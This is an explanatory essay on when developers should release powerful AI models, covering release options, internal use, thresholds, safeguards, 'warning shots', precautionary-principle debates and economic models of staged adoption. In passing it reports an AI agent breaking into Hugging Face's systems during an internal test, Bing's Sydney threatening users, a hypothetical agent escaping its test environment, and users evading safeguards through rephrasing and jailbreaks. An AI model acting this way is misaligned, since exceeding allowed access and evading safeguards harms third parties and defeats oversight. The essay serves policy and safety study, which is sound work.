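# Precaution in Releasing Powerful AI Models, and the Role of Warning Shots

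## What a release decision is, and what counts as a warning shot

A release decision is a developer's choice of whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards to make an AI model available. The developers here are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. Their models write software, answer scientific questions and find security flaws, and the same skill is often useful to both attackers and defenders. A developer tests a new model before deciding, but tests cover only part of what the model can do, and much of the evidence about harm comes after people start using it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to guide, calls the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can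 entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

### From secrecy to published weights

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Release options therefore differ first in who holds a copy, and then in who may use the model and how freely. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and Bengio and colleagues use seven. Five levels are enough to describe the release decisions of 2026.

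| Option | Who can use the model | Example | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff and systems | Google's Flamingo | Everything, unless the weights leak |
| Limited access | Selected organisations or vetted users | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Access, user by user |
| Public version with safeguards | Anyone with an account, within limits the developer sets | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Access and features; fixes reach everyone at once |
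| Open access | Anyone, through code, sometimes with the option of retraining the model for a special purpose | OpenAI's GPT-5 | The same, though outside products may by then depend on the model |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone who downloads a copy | DeepSeek R1, Meta's Llama 4 | Almost nothing |

One model can occupy several rows at once. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI was restricting the strongest hacking-related functions of its new model while preparing a version for the general public, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In a staged release, a developer moves down the table step by step as evidence about risks comes in. OpenAI did this in 2019 with the language model GPT-2, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months. Solaiman, who tracked releases from 2018 to 2022, found that openness was usual before GPT-2 and that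 large companies became more closed afterwards.

A developer can reverse a release as long as it runs the model on its own computers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small group of business users on a hosted service because the developer can update or shut down every running copy if a problem turns up. Publishing the weights ends that control. Download sites can delete the files, which stops many casual users, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, a determined person can keep a copy or post it elsewhere. Nobody has to install the developer's fixes, and a user can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

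The line is less firm in practice than in the table. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days into the hosted phase. Withdrawing a hosted model also doesn't undo what people have already done with it, such as stealing a database. Still, a developer that withholds a model's weights can publish them later, but cannot withdraw them once they are published. Much of the case for caution rests on this difference, though delay also does harm, for instance by keeping the model from security teams that would have used it to find and repair flaws.

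### Agents, and harm before release

A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent is a model that carries out many steps with tools, such as running code or browsing, with little human direction. While a chatbot can describe how an attack on a weak network might go, an agent can scan the network, write the attack program, run it, read the error message and try again, for hours. No person approves each step, so a bad plan can take effect before anyone notices it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls the extreme case "long-range autonomy", meaning the ability to execute a long sequence of actions, sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack, without a human directing it.

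Release decisions don't cover every way an agent can do harm, because it can also do harm during internal use, when the company that built the model runs it in training, testing or daily work, before or without release. In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking skill, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

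Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that internal models can be riskier than public ones. Internal models often have access to the company's code, training systems and model weights. They are usually more capable than any model on sale, and staff may run versions without the usual safety filters. Outsiders see little of this. The period of internal use can also be long. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, and Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Delaney and colleagues also worry that an employee could misuse a powerful system or steal it.

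Kwon and Casper (2026) also point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that when a public product misbehaves, people notice and the company often responds, but that companies face no comparable pressure over a system only employees see. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Keeping a model secret is therefore the most cautious option for preventing misuse by outsiders, but it does much less to prevent harm from the model's own actions.

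### Thresholds, safeguards and marginal risk

Developers have tried to settle some of these questions in advance. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set beforehand, at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. One example is OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. (A model can also reach it by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction.)

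A safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the lower "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, while a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The framework covers severe harms, which OpenAI defines as those that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such policies in 2025, and note that most of this risk management remains voluntary.

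Developers can state some thresholds more precisely than others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one for AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily and that have enough access and capacity for deceit to carry out damaging sabotage. In the near term, these are mostly systems at work inside AI companies. Deciding whether a model fits that description takes a good deal of judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is partly numerical. One way to meet it is for AI progress to run at double its earlier rate, with automation plausibly a substantial cause.

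A model that crosses a threshold can still be released. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the unreleased Astra had reached the Critical level. Because of this doubt, it paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Four weeks later it released GPT-6 Astra to the public. Its *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as OpenAI's first at the Critical level and said the company had significantly strengthened the protections.

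Those protections are called safeguards, and they make a model less likely to cause harm. One example is a filter that blocks requests for working attack code. Some safeguards are part of the model, like the refusals it learns in training, while others surround it, like monitoring, or isolation that limits which computers an agent can reach. Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes get past safeguards by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. No single safeguard is dependable, so developers layer several. Safeguards also interfere with legitimate work. Axios reported that, before the public launch, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might wrongly flag harmless activity and interrupt long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

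Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. If a new model gives an attacker no more help than one already free to download, its marginal risk is close to zero, however dangerous both may be. Marginal risk is a sensible way to judge a single release, but it can mislead over a series because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, small increases compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten releases makes some kind of attack 10% more frequent than it was before. Each release looks tolerable compared with the previous one, but after all ten the attacks are about 2.6 times as frequent.

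The choice of baseline therefore affects how much risk a model appears to add. OpenAI sets its High threshold for biology by comparison with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic offers a world with only the best models of 2023 as a reference point for its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons. Fixed dates like these include the risk that has accumulated over successive releases. A developer that compares its model with one a rival released last month will usually find that it adds little risk.

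### Three meanings of "warning shot"

A warning shot is an incident short of catastrophe that people take as evidence that a catastrophe is possible. Writers on AI use the phrase for at least three different things, which are not equally strong evidence.

The mildest kind of warning shot is a demonstration of dangerous ability, in which researchers test what a model can do under controlled conditions. The evaluations that caused alarm about Astra are an example. They are evidence of what the model can do, but a sceptic can fairly reply that nobody has seen it do such a thing unprompted. That objection is weaker against a near miss, in which something goes wrong that nobody arranged, and luck or a quick response prevents serious harm. People can still disagree about how bad it could have become.

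Another class consists of incidents with real victims. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a cyber-espionage campaign in which, by its account, a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work. The harm in such a case has already happened, but it may be of a familiar kind, and people can blame the spies instead of the tool. The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to classify. The company was a real victim, but people who fear a far more damaging escape of the same sort regard the intrusion as a near miss.

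In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, the essayist Gwern doubts that the term is as useful as people assume, because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happened, or people would call it a disaster, so one observer sees a warning where another sees a minor bug that the company has already patched. Someone who promises to take a risk seriously after a warning shot therefore hasn't specified what evidence would convince them.

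Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some of its users in 2023. It had no means of carrying out the threats, so people found them funny and turned them into memes. Gwern argues that early signs of a dangerous tendency will often look like this, because a system too weak to do damage looks incompetent when it tries. Similarly, some people conclude from the nuclear near misses of the Cold War that the world came close to disaster, while others conclude that the danger was overblown because no war followed. Investigators of industrial accidents regularly find earlier faults that staff had learned to accept because they had caused no harm, a pattern known as the normalisation of deviance.

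The argument works best against near misses and small oddities. It is weaker against incidents with victims, which common usage counts as warning shots but Gwern's narrow definition excludes. People can also avoid at least some of the circularity by writing down beforehand what they would accept as a warning. A capability threshold does roughly that for test results. OpenAI had published its definition of Critical more than a year before Astra's results came in, so the company could not easily treat them as a curiosity. No government or company has an equally settled definition for near misses.

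People who accept all of this still disagree about what a developer should do. Some would withhold a powerful model until its developer has shown it is safe, and others would release it in stages and learn along the way. Some expect that only a serious incident will force restraint, while their critics think such incidents and the dangers behind them are overstated. These disagreements come largely from different views on whether anyone can foresee the danger, whether incidents change regulation, and whether one developer's restraint lowers the risk when its competitors carry on.

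## The case for withholding a model until its safety is shown

People who would withhold a powerful model until its developer has shown it is safe usually rely on the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which serious possible harm can justify restraint before anyone has proved the harm. The principle comes from environmental policy. West Germany applied it to acid rain and North Sea pollution in the 1970s, and the European Union later wrote it into its treaty. Much of its appeal comes from past failures. *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts that regulators disregarded the danger of asbestos for lack of proof, and that by the time scientists had established the link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

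The principle comes in several versions, and a developer deciding whether to release an agent would get quite different instructions from them.

### Who has to prove what

The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Suppose a developer's agent breaks out of its test environment in one trial out of fifty, and nobody knows whether it would do the same when customers use it. A developer that accepts the weak version cannot use that uncertainty as a reason to carry on as before. But the weak version doesn't specify what to do instead, which could be anything from adding a filter to keeping the model in-house permanently.

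The weak form of the precautionary principle rules out the bad argument that precautions should wait for conclusive proof of harm. Critics call this trivial because hardly anyone demands certainty before taking a precaution, but the historical record suggests it is useful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to many cases in which opponents of regulation argued against acting, despite real evidence of harm, because nobody had proved the link conclusively. However, the weak form can't settle whether to release a model.

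The strong form goes further by moving the burden of proof. Its standard text is the Wingspread Statement, agreed on by some thirty scientists, lawyers and activists in 1998, which places the burden on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". For AI, the developer would have to show that its agent is safe enough to release, instead of others having to show that it is dangerous. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, notes that this text, unlike the Rio one, doesn't mention costs and isn't limited to serious or irreversible harm. He also identifies a "super-strong" form, under which the activity stays banned until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Read literally, that requires certainty, which no developer could provide for a general-purpose model.

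Most defenders of the strong form want proof up to some threshold, so how strict their position is depends on where they set it. In March 2023, an open letter called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to write safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Kaivanto equates that legal standard with a probability above 99%. This threshold is demanding, but a developer could at least argue about whether its system had met it.

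The best argument for moving the burden of proof to developers is about incentives. If a company may release anything that nobody has shown to be dangerous, it has little reason to look hard for dangers, because whatever it finds can only delay the product. If it has to make a case for safety, it must pay for the research. Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong form of the principle because it makes firms study the risks of their products before harm occurs. He denies that this means eliminating all risk or ignoring trade-offs. The argument doesn't depend on an extreme standard of proof, and it seems to apply especially well to AI, where the developer has the model, the computing power and the staff to test it, and outsiders often have none of these.

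### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the strong form for a different reason. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argues that it "leads in no direction at all". Regulating something and leaving it alone both create risks, so a rule against imposing unproven risks forbids every option.

Withholding an AI model can also put people at risk. If a developer withholds an agent that is good at finding security flaws, hospitals and banks keep flaws that it would have found, and criminals may discover some of them by other means. Those who want to withhold the model can't prove that this risk is small.

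Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems usable only because people look at some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and they worry more about hazards that come easily to mind. Both habits could distort a release decision. If a released agent wrecks a company's network, the press can report who was harmed and who was responsible, but nobody can identify a company that a withheld agent would have saved.

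Defenders reply that hardly anyone holds the principle Sunstein attacks. They say that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel reviewed the cases that critics cite as excessive precaution. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that governments had often imposed no regulation, and that where they had, the measures were mostly narrow and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. Failures to act, by contrast, have repeatedly led to serious and lasting harm. This is decent evidence about chemicals and pollutants but weaker evidence about AI models, because withholding an agent can deprive security teams of a tool they badly want.

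So the reply needs a more exact statement of when the danger is severe enough, and Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, supplied one in 2006.

### Confining the principle to catastrophe

Gardiner starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In his example, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely the bullet is, B is the sensible choice.

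As a general rule maximin is far too timid, since it would keep people at home to avoid traffic accidents. Gardiner therefore restricts it to situations that meet four conditions, which he bases on the work of John Rawls:

- Nobody has reliable information about how likely the outcomes are.
- The people deciding care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the safe option.
- The options that maximin rejects could end in something unacceptable.
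- The threats are realistic.

A capable agent meets some of these conditions more clearly than others. The unacceptable outcome is the easiest to establish, because few people would accept the severe harms that OpenAI's framework covers. The requirement of realism excludes most models but not all. Hopster, a philosopher who writes about decisions under climate uncertainty, reports that scholars on every side seem to agree that precaution needs a realistic possibility of harm, not a far-fetched fantasy. A science-fiction scenario about a modest chatbot doesn't meet this requirement, but test results can show that a threat is realistic, for example when an agent has attacked well-defended systems in a controlled trial.

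Reliable probabilities of catastrophe are mostly unavailable. A developer can measure how often its agent succeeds at a practice attack, but can't infer from that how likely a catastrophe is once millions of strangers have access. In *‘We simply do not know’*, a later article on decisions without known probabilities, Sunstein asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. Such total ignorance is rare in regulation, though, and people can often put bounds on a risk. The case for caution may also hold even with better information. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two grounds for focusing on bad outcomes. The first is that nobody can assign sharp probabilities. The second is risk-avoidance, the view that worse scenarios deserve extra weight in any case, which could still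 justify caution if a developer learned the odds.

The argument for withholding is weakest on the remaining condition, which concerns gains. Developers, customers and patients waiting for new drugs all care a great deal about what capable models could do. Sunstein objects that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also give up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. The condition is much easier to meet if release is only delayed. Few people would lose much if an agent arrived six weeks late, though many might if it never arrived. Gardiner's conditions therefore support a limited delay for an agent with demonstrated dangerous abilities, but not withholding it indefinitely.

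Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, applies maximin to AI more freely. He argues that when a technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, regulating it is better than waiting for someone to quantify the risk. The law he defends arguably satisfied Gardiner's condition anyway. It would have imposed only basic safety requirements on developers, so adopting it would have sacrificed little. A ban on release would need a stronger argument.

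Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, finds Gardiner's version close to trivial. Every sensible rule recommends a precaution that sacrifices almost nothing and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, but real policy disputes are about precautions that require large sacrifices and may not work. Gardiner's conditions give no guidance when they are only partly met, as is usually the case for an AI developer. Sunstein's approach in the later article is more useful. He asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin picks the first because its worst outcome is better. That choice is reasonable if the one-point difference between the worst outcomes is a matter of life and death, but not if it is a minor expense.

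Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, still calls the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in most circumstances. But he now accepts strong protective measures when the probabilities are unknown, the catastrophe is genuine and waiting to learn more before acting would be imprudent. His position on catastrophic harm is no longer very far from that of precaution's defenders.

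### When withholding could be catastrophic too

Restricting the principle to catastrophes doesn't fully answer Sunstein, because a precaution can also lead to a catastrophe. Some defenders add a minimum standard of evidence that a threat must meet before the principle applies. But Steel shows that if the precaution's own dangers meet the same standard, the principle still recommends both taking the precaution and avoiding it.

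His own solution is proportionality, meaning roughly that the precaution should match how plausible and severe the threat is. He turns this into two tests. Under the consistency test, the rule that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it. Under the efficiency test, people should choose the cheapest of the precautions that pass the first test. He fixes a safety target, then looks for the least demanding standard of evidence that still produces a consistent rule.

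A crude rule for agents would forbid any decision that could possibly lead to a catastrophic cyberattack. Releasing an agent could possibly lead to one, but so could withholding it, if a defender would have used it to fix the vulnerability that an attacker later exploits. The rule forbids both choices, so it fails the consistency test, as Sunstein would predict.

A better rule requires more evidence. If controlled tests show that an agent can break into well-defended systems without help, the developer keeps it from the general public until its safeguards have withstood determined attempts to defeat them. The rule would also forbid withholding the agent only if there were comparably good evidence that keeping it from the public leads to catastrophic attacks. Such evidence is usually lacking, though it might exist if attackers already used an equally strong model and defenders had nothing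 to match it. Even then, the developer could remove most of the danger by giving the agent to defenders alone, which would sacrifice less than withholding it from everyone. Under Steel's tests, limited access is therefore usually preferable to complete secrecy, as long as it meets the same safety target.

The reply to Sunstein works best for AI when a developer is considering whether to publish the weights of an agent that has crossed a severe capability threshold, because publication is permanent while a delay lasts months. It works less well for a hosted model that the developer can switch off, and it gets weaker the longer a model is withheld, as flaws go unrepaired and research goes undone. The principle covers only catastrophe, so it doesn't apply to everyday harms such as spam or faulty code, which call for ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

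### The value of waiting

Economists have reached a similar conclusion about irreversible choices without any special rule for catastrophes. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions with uncertain outcomes, where the uncertainty may shrink with time and at least one option cannot be undone. They showed that the reversible options are then worth more because they preserve the chance to decide later with better information. Economists call this extra worth quasi-option value, and it exists even for people who don't mind risk. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rainforest, which can still be logged next year if it is left standing this year. Clearing it now gives up every other use, including uses that nobody has discovered yet.

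Claude Henry published a closely related result in the same year. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich later showed that the prospect of learning more doesn't always favour caution now. People who expect good information soon may reasonably take more risk today because they will be better able to adjust later. Whether this outweighs the reasons for caution depends on their attitudes to risk. Doing nothing can also cause irreversible harm. Greenhouse gases that a country fails to cut stay in the atmosphere for a century or more, and a theft of medical records that a withheld agent would have prevented can't be undone.

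To see how these considerations combine, suppose a developer has a finished model whose release would bring a benefit V of 100. There is a 5% chance (p) that the model is dangerous, in which case release also causes a loss L of 1,000, for a net result of −900. The developer can release now or first spend some months on tests that would detect a dangerous model 80% of the time (d). The delay causes a loss of 10 (c). If the tests find a danger, the developer withholds the model and gets no benefit from it.

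Releasing now is worth V − pL, or 100 − 50 = 50. If the developer waits, there is a 4% chance (5% × 80%) that the tests catch a dangerous model and a 96% chance that the release goes ahead, including a 1% chance that the model is dangerous and the tests missed it. Subtracting the expected loss from a missed danger (10) and the cost of delay (10), waiting is worth 96 − 10 − 10 = 76.

The difference comes from the dangerous models that the tests catch. Each one saves the developer L − V, or 900, so waiting wins whenever

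p × d × (L − V) > c.

Here the left side is 36 and the right side is 10. The result is fairly sensitive to the inputs, as the table shows.

| Case | Release now | Wait and test | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 50 | 76 | Wait |
| Chance of danger 0.5% instead of 5% | 95 | 88.6 | Release |
| Tests detect 20% of dangerous models instead of 80% | 50 | 49 | Release, narrowly |
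| Loss 200 instead of 1,000, because the developer can withdraw the model in time | 90 | 84 | Release |

With the other numbers unchanged, waiting stops being worthwhile when the chance of danger falls below about 1.4%, when the tests detect fewer than about 22% of dangerous models, or when the loss from delay exceeds 36. The last row of the table illustrates Arrow and Fisher's point. If the developer can pull the model back before most of the damage happens, the loss from releasing a dangerous model shrinks, and once it is below 350, the same delay is no longer worthwhile.

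The example leaves out false alarms. If the tests also wrongly failed 10% of safe models, the value of waiting would drop from 76 to 66.5, which is still more than 50. At a false-alarm rate of about 27%, waiting would no longer have an advantage.

A model that passes the tests is about 98.96% likely to be safe, just below the 99% that Kaivanto associates with proof beyond reasonable doubt. Releasing the model at that point is clearly worthwhile on these numbers, but a developer held to the legal standard would have to keep testing.

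Maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcomes, instead selects never releasing the model, the only option with a tolerable worst case. Because the tests can miss a danger, the worst outcome of waiting is −910, slightly worse than the −900 of releasing at once. Under maximin, tests therefore have no value unless they are conclusive. Someone who wants to withhold a model *until* tests have been run needs the value-of-waiting argument, with at least rough probabilities.

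### What economists derive for AI

In the example, the tests work equally well whether or not anyone outside the company uses the model. Economists who have modelled AI adoption disagree about that assumption, which is largely why their advice differs.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Society learns by watching, because the longer no disaster happens, the less likely it is that one is coming. As an illustration, if people initially see a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and such a disaster would arrive at a rate of 10% a year, their estimate should fall to about 8% after ten years without one.

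A sector should adopt the technology once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. This expected loss is the product of the current belief that there will be a disaster, the rate at which disasters arrive, the chance that the sector can't switch back, and the lifetime loss from being stuck. With a 20% belief, a 10% arrival rate and a 50% chance of being stuck, the yearly gain must exceed 1% of that lifetime loss. After ten years without a disaster, the threshold falls to about 0.4%. Sectors with less to lose therefore adopt earlier than the dangerous ones. Under reasonable conditions, adoption starts slowly and speeds up only when people are fairly sure there will be no disaster.

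Acemoglu and Lensman find that, beyond an initial period, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. They assume that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster progress would make a disaster worse. And when most of the benefits lie in the future, a short delay gives up only a small share of them. They also find that private companies can adopt the technology too quickly, because the companies bear only part of the social damage. One remedy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

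This conclusion relies on the assumption that society learns about a technology's harms at the same speed however little it uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this during the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. With no adoption, nobody learns whether AI is harmful, so a delay only postpones finding out.

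The effect on the advice is large. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 5, and that people value the second period at 90% of the first. Someone who expected to learn nothing would adopt AI only if the chance of harm was below 20%. If adoption is reversible and reveals whether AI is harmful, full adoption is worthwhile up to about a 32% chance of harm, because people can use what they learn in the first period to decide whether to continue in the second. (The 2024 draft prints the formula for this cut-off with a minus sign where the payoffs in the same proof imply a plus.) Gans concludes that even a moderate pessimist should sometimes speed up adoption.

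If adoption can't be reversed, the best policy is more cautious. With the same numbers, immediate full adoption makes sense only when the chance of harm is below about 12%. Above that, a partial start is better. At 15%, the best first step is to adopt AI in roughly 73% of its possible uses. Irreversibility therefore matters in both Gans's model and Acemoglu and Lensman's, but in Gans's it leads to a smaller start rather than a period of pure waiting.

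Which account of learning is right depends on the harm. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, mentions misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. That seems correct, since a laboratory can't reproduce a school system. A developer can learn much more about hacking ability by testing a model in isolation, and OpenAI's tests gave cause for concern about Astra before the public had access to it, though how far such tests can be trusted is a separate dispute. Gans's argument also depends on society being able to correct itself in the second period. He is mostly concerned with harms that have recent precedents, and his argument is much weaker for a harm that could be catastrophic the first time it occurs.

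In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) describe an option between full release and waiting, in which a developer first tries the model on a limited group of users. A larger group is more likely to reveal how harmful the model is. They assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society about harm to third parties, and that the regulator can't observe what a developer believes. Under these assumptions, taxes don't solve the problem. A developer that thinks harm is unlikely will expect to pay little under a tax on actual damage, so it will test too little and release too readily. A tax based on expected damage can correct the final release decision, but may lead to too much experimentation beforehand.

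They propose that a regulator decide in two stages. It first either approves the model or requires a trial of a specified size. If there is a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to permit full release or order the model's withdrawal. Financial regulators already run similar trials. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set up a "sandbox" in 2015 in which firms test new products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. Kaivanto likewise describes a middle zone between blocking and allowing a technology, in which the regulator permits a trial and monitors it. He puts the sandbox in this zone because the limits on its size and duration reduce the harm a mistake can do.

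These models differ in their assumptions about d, the chance in the worked example that a delay reveals the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that time alone provides the information. For the harms Gans considers, d is close to zero until people use the AI model. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a modest trial can raise d with modest drawbacks.

This advice is for a government or an idealised planner. A developer acting alone is in a different position, particularly if rivals release similar models in the meantime. All three models also assume that damage grows with the extent of use, a limitation that matters more for agents than for earlier software. Acemoglu and Lensman add up the damage over the sectors that have adopted the technology, Gans multiplies it by the adoption rate, and Guerreiro and colleagues make it proportional to the number of users. This suits misinformation or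 harm to students' learning, where a trial on 1% of users does roughly 1% of the damage. But a single copy of an agent that can break into a company's network can do serious damage by breaking in once.

### Precaution before release

A rule that applied only to public release would not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during an internal test. In the economic models, damage depends on the extent of public use, so the predicted damage from OpenAI's unreleased prototype was zero.

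The worked example also leaves out any harm done during the months of testing. Suppose a dangerous model that the tests would catch does a quarter of its damage while the developer is testing it. The expected damage during testing is then 4% of 250, or 10, and the value of waiting falls from 76 to 66. Waiting still beats immediate release, but on these numbers the developer should be willing to spend up to 10 before the tests start on isolating the model so thoroughly that nothing gets out. If two-thirds of the damage happened during testing, waiting would be slightly worse than releasing at once, and a careful developer would first have to make the tests safe.

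Testing a dangerous agent also differs from testing a dangerous chemical. To find out whether an agent can escape from an isolated network, the tester has to give it tools and a reason to try. A more realistic test is more informative, but it is also more dangerous if the isolation fails. In the example's terms, efforts to raise d can also increase the damage done during testing, so a developer that raises d without checking for that damage may end up worse off.

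The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* gives further reasons why checks before release come too late. Companies sometimes create dangerous models, by accident or deliberately for safety research, and decide not to release them. Someone could still steal those models from the company's computers or release them by mistake. Meta lost control of its LLaMA model this way. Some agents may also keep learning while they work, so the results of earlier tests may no longer apply to them.

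Running an agent with tools and network access therefore calls for precaution, whoever is using it. Under the weak form of the principle, a developer that suspected a dangerous ability could not put off isolating the model just because the tests were unfinished. Under the strong form, the developer would need to show that its isolation holds before running the agent at full strength. It would perhaps need to show this to someone outside the company, since outsiders bear some of the risk and can't see internal use. Steel's efficiency test also supports isolation, because isolating the model better sacrifices much less than abandoning it. OpenAI's pause on some internal Astra work was a precaution of this kind, although it came after the intrusion.

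The Centre for Future Generations would intervene earlier still. It wants governments to define which systems are too risky to develop and to require safety guarantees before development begins. This would prevent harm during training and testing, which a release rule cannot do. But before training there is no model to test, so the developer and the regulator would have to rely on forecasts and the behaviour of earlier systems. A delay at that stage has the value Arrow and Fisher described only if people use it to learn, for example by building better isolation or studying existing models. Otherwise, they accept the drawbacks of delay and only postpone the risk.

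## The case for limited and staged release

OpenAI and Anthropic accept part of the precautionary argument, and both have held back models they considered dangerous. But they would rather measure what a powerful model can do, add safeguards to match, and widen access in steps, starting with people who can use the model to repair software. Neither thinks such a model should stay in-house until someone has proved it safe.

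### Why developers want to release in steps

OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment". The company releases a series of gradually stronger models, watches how people use and misuse each one, and applies what it learns to the next. The reasoning is close to Gans's case for learning by doing. Millions of users will try many kinds of misuse that a company's testers did not think of. Gradual release also lets banks, hospitals and governments adjust to several small changes instead of one large one after years of secrecy.

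The record on cybersecurity gives this some support. OpenAI released its first model with High cyber capability in February 2026, and *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company has strengthened its safeguards at every launch since. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, OpenAI added detectors that look for signs of abuse in the model's internal activity. It also got better at blocking universal jailbreaks, which can get past safeguards on almost any request. However, OpenAI found those jailbreaks with its own automated attackers. The example therefore shows that safeguards can improve from one model to the next, but not that the public had to use the models first.

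Learning from use is safe only if the early harm is small and somebody notices it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a mostly critical commentary on the 2025 text, supports the developers on this point, arguing that misuse of a hosted model is relatively low-stakes because small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse, and the company can then withdraw the model. That seems right for fraud and routine hacking, but it is less convincing for an agent that could disable a critical system the first time it succeeds.

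A developer that withdraws a hosted model may also be unable to withdraw imitations of it. Anthropic has identified large-scale attempts to "distill" its models, meaning to train a rival model on their answers. Such a rival approximates the original's abilities, possibly without any safeguards, and remains usable after the developer switches the original off.

Letting defenders use a model first gives them time to repair flaws before attackers have the same model. How much this helps depends on how fast defenders can make repairs. Suppose a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in a set of widely used programs, and the maintainers can repair 50 a week. A nine-week head start removes 450 flaws and leaves 550 for attackers. Doubling the speed of repair would help as much as doubling the head start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing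 and patching flaws.

### How the two frameworks handle a release

Safety frameworks are supposed to turn this approach into rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. The company was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but OpenAI judged Astra by the existing thresholds.

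| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Areas with thresholds | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research |
| What the company has to conclude | That its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Whether the benefits justify the risks, with its reasons |
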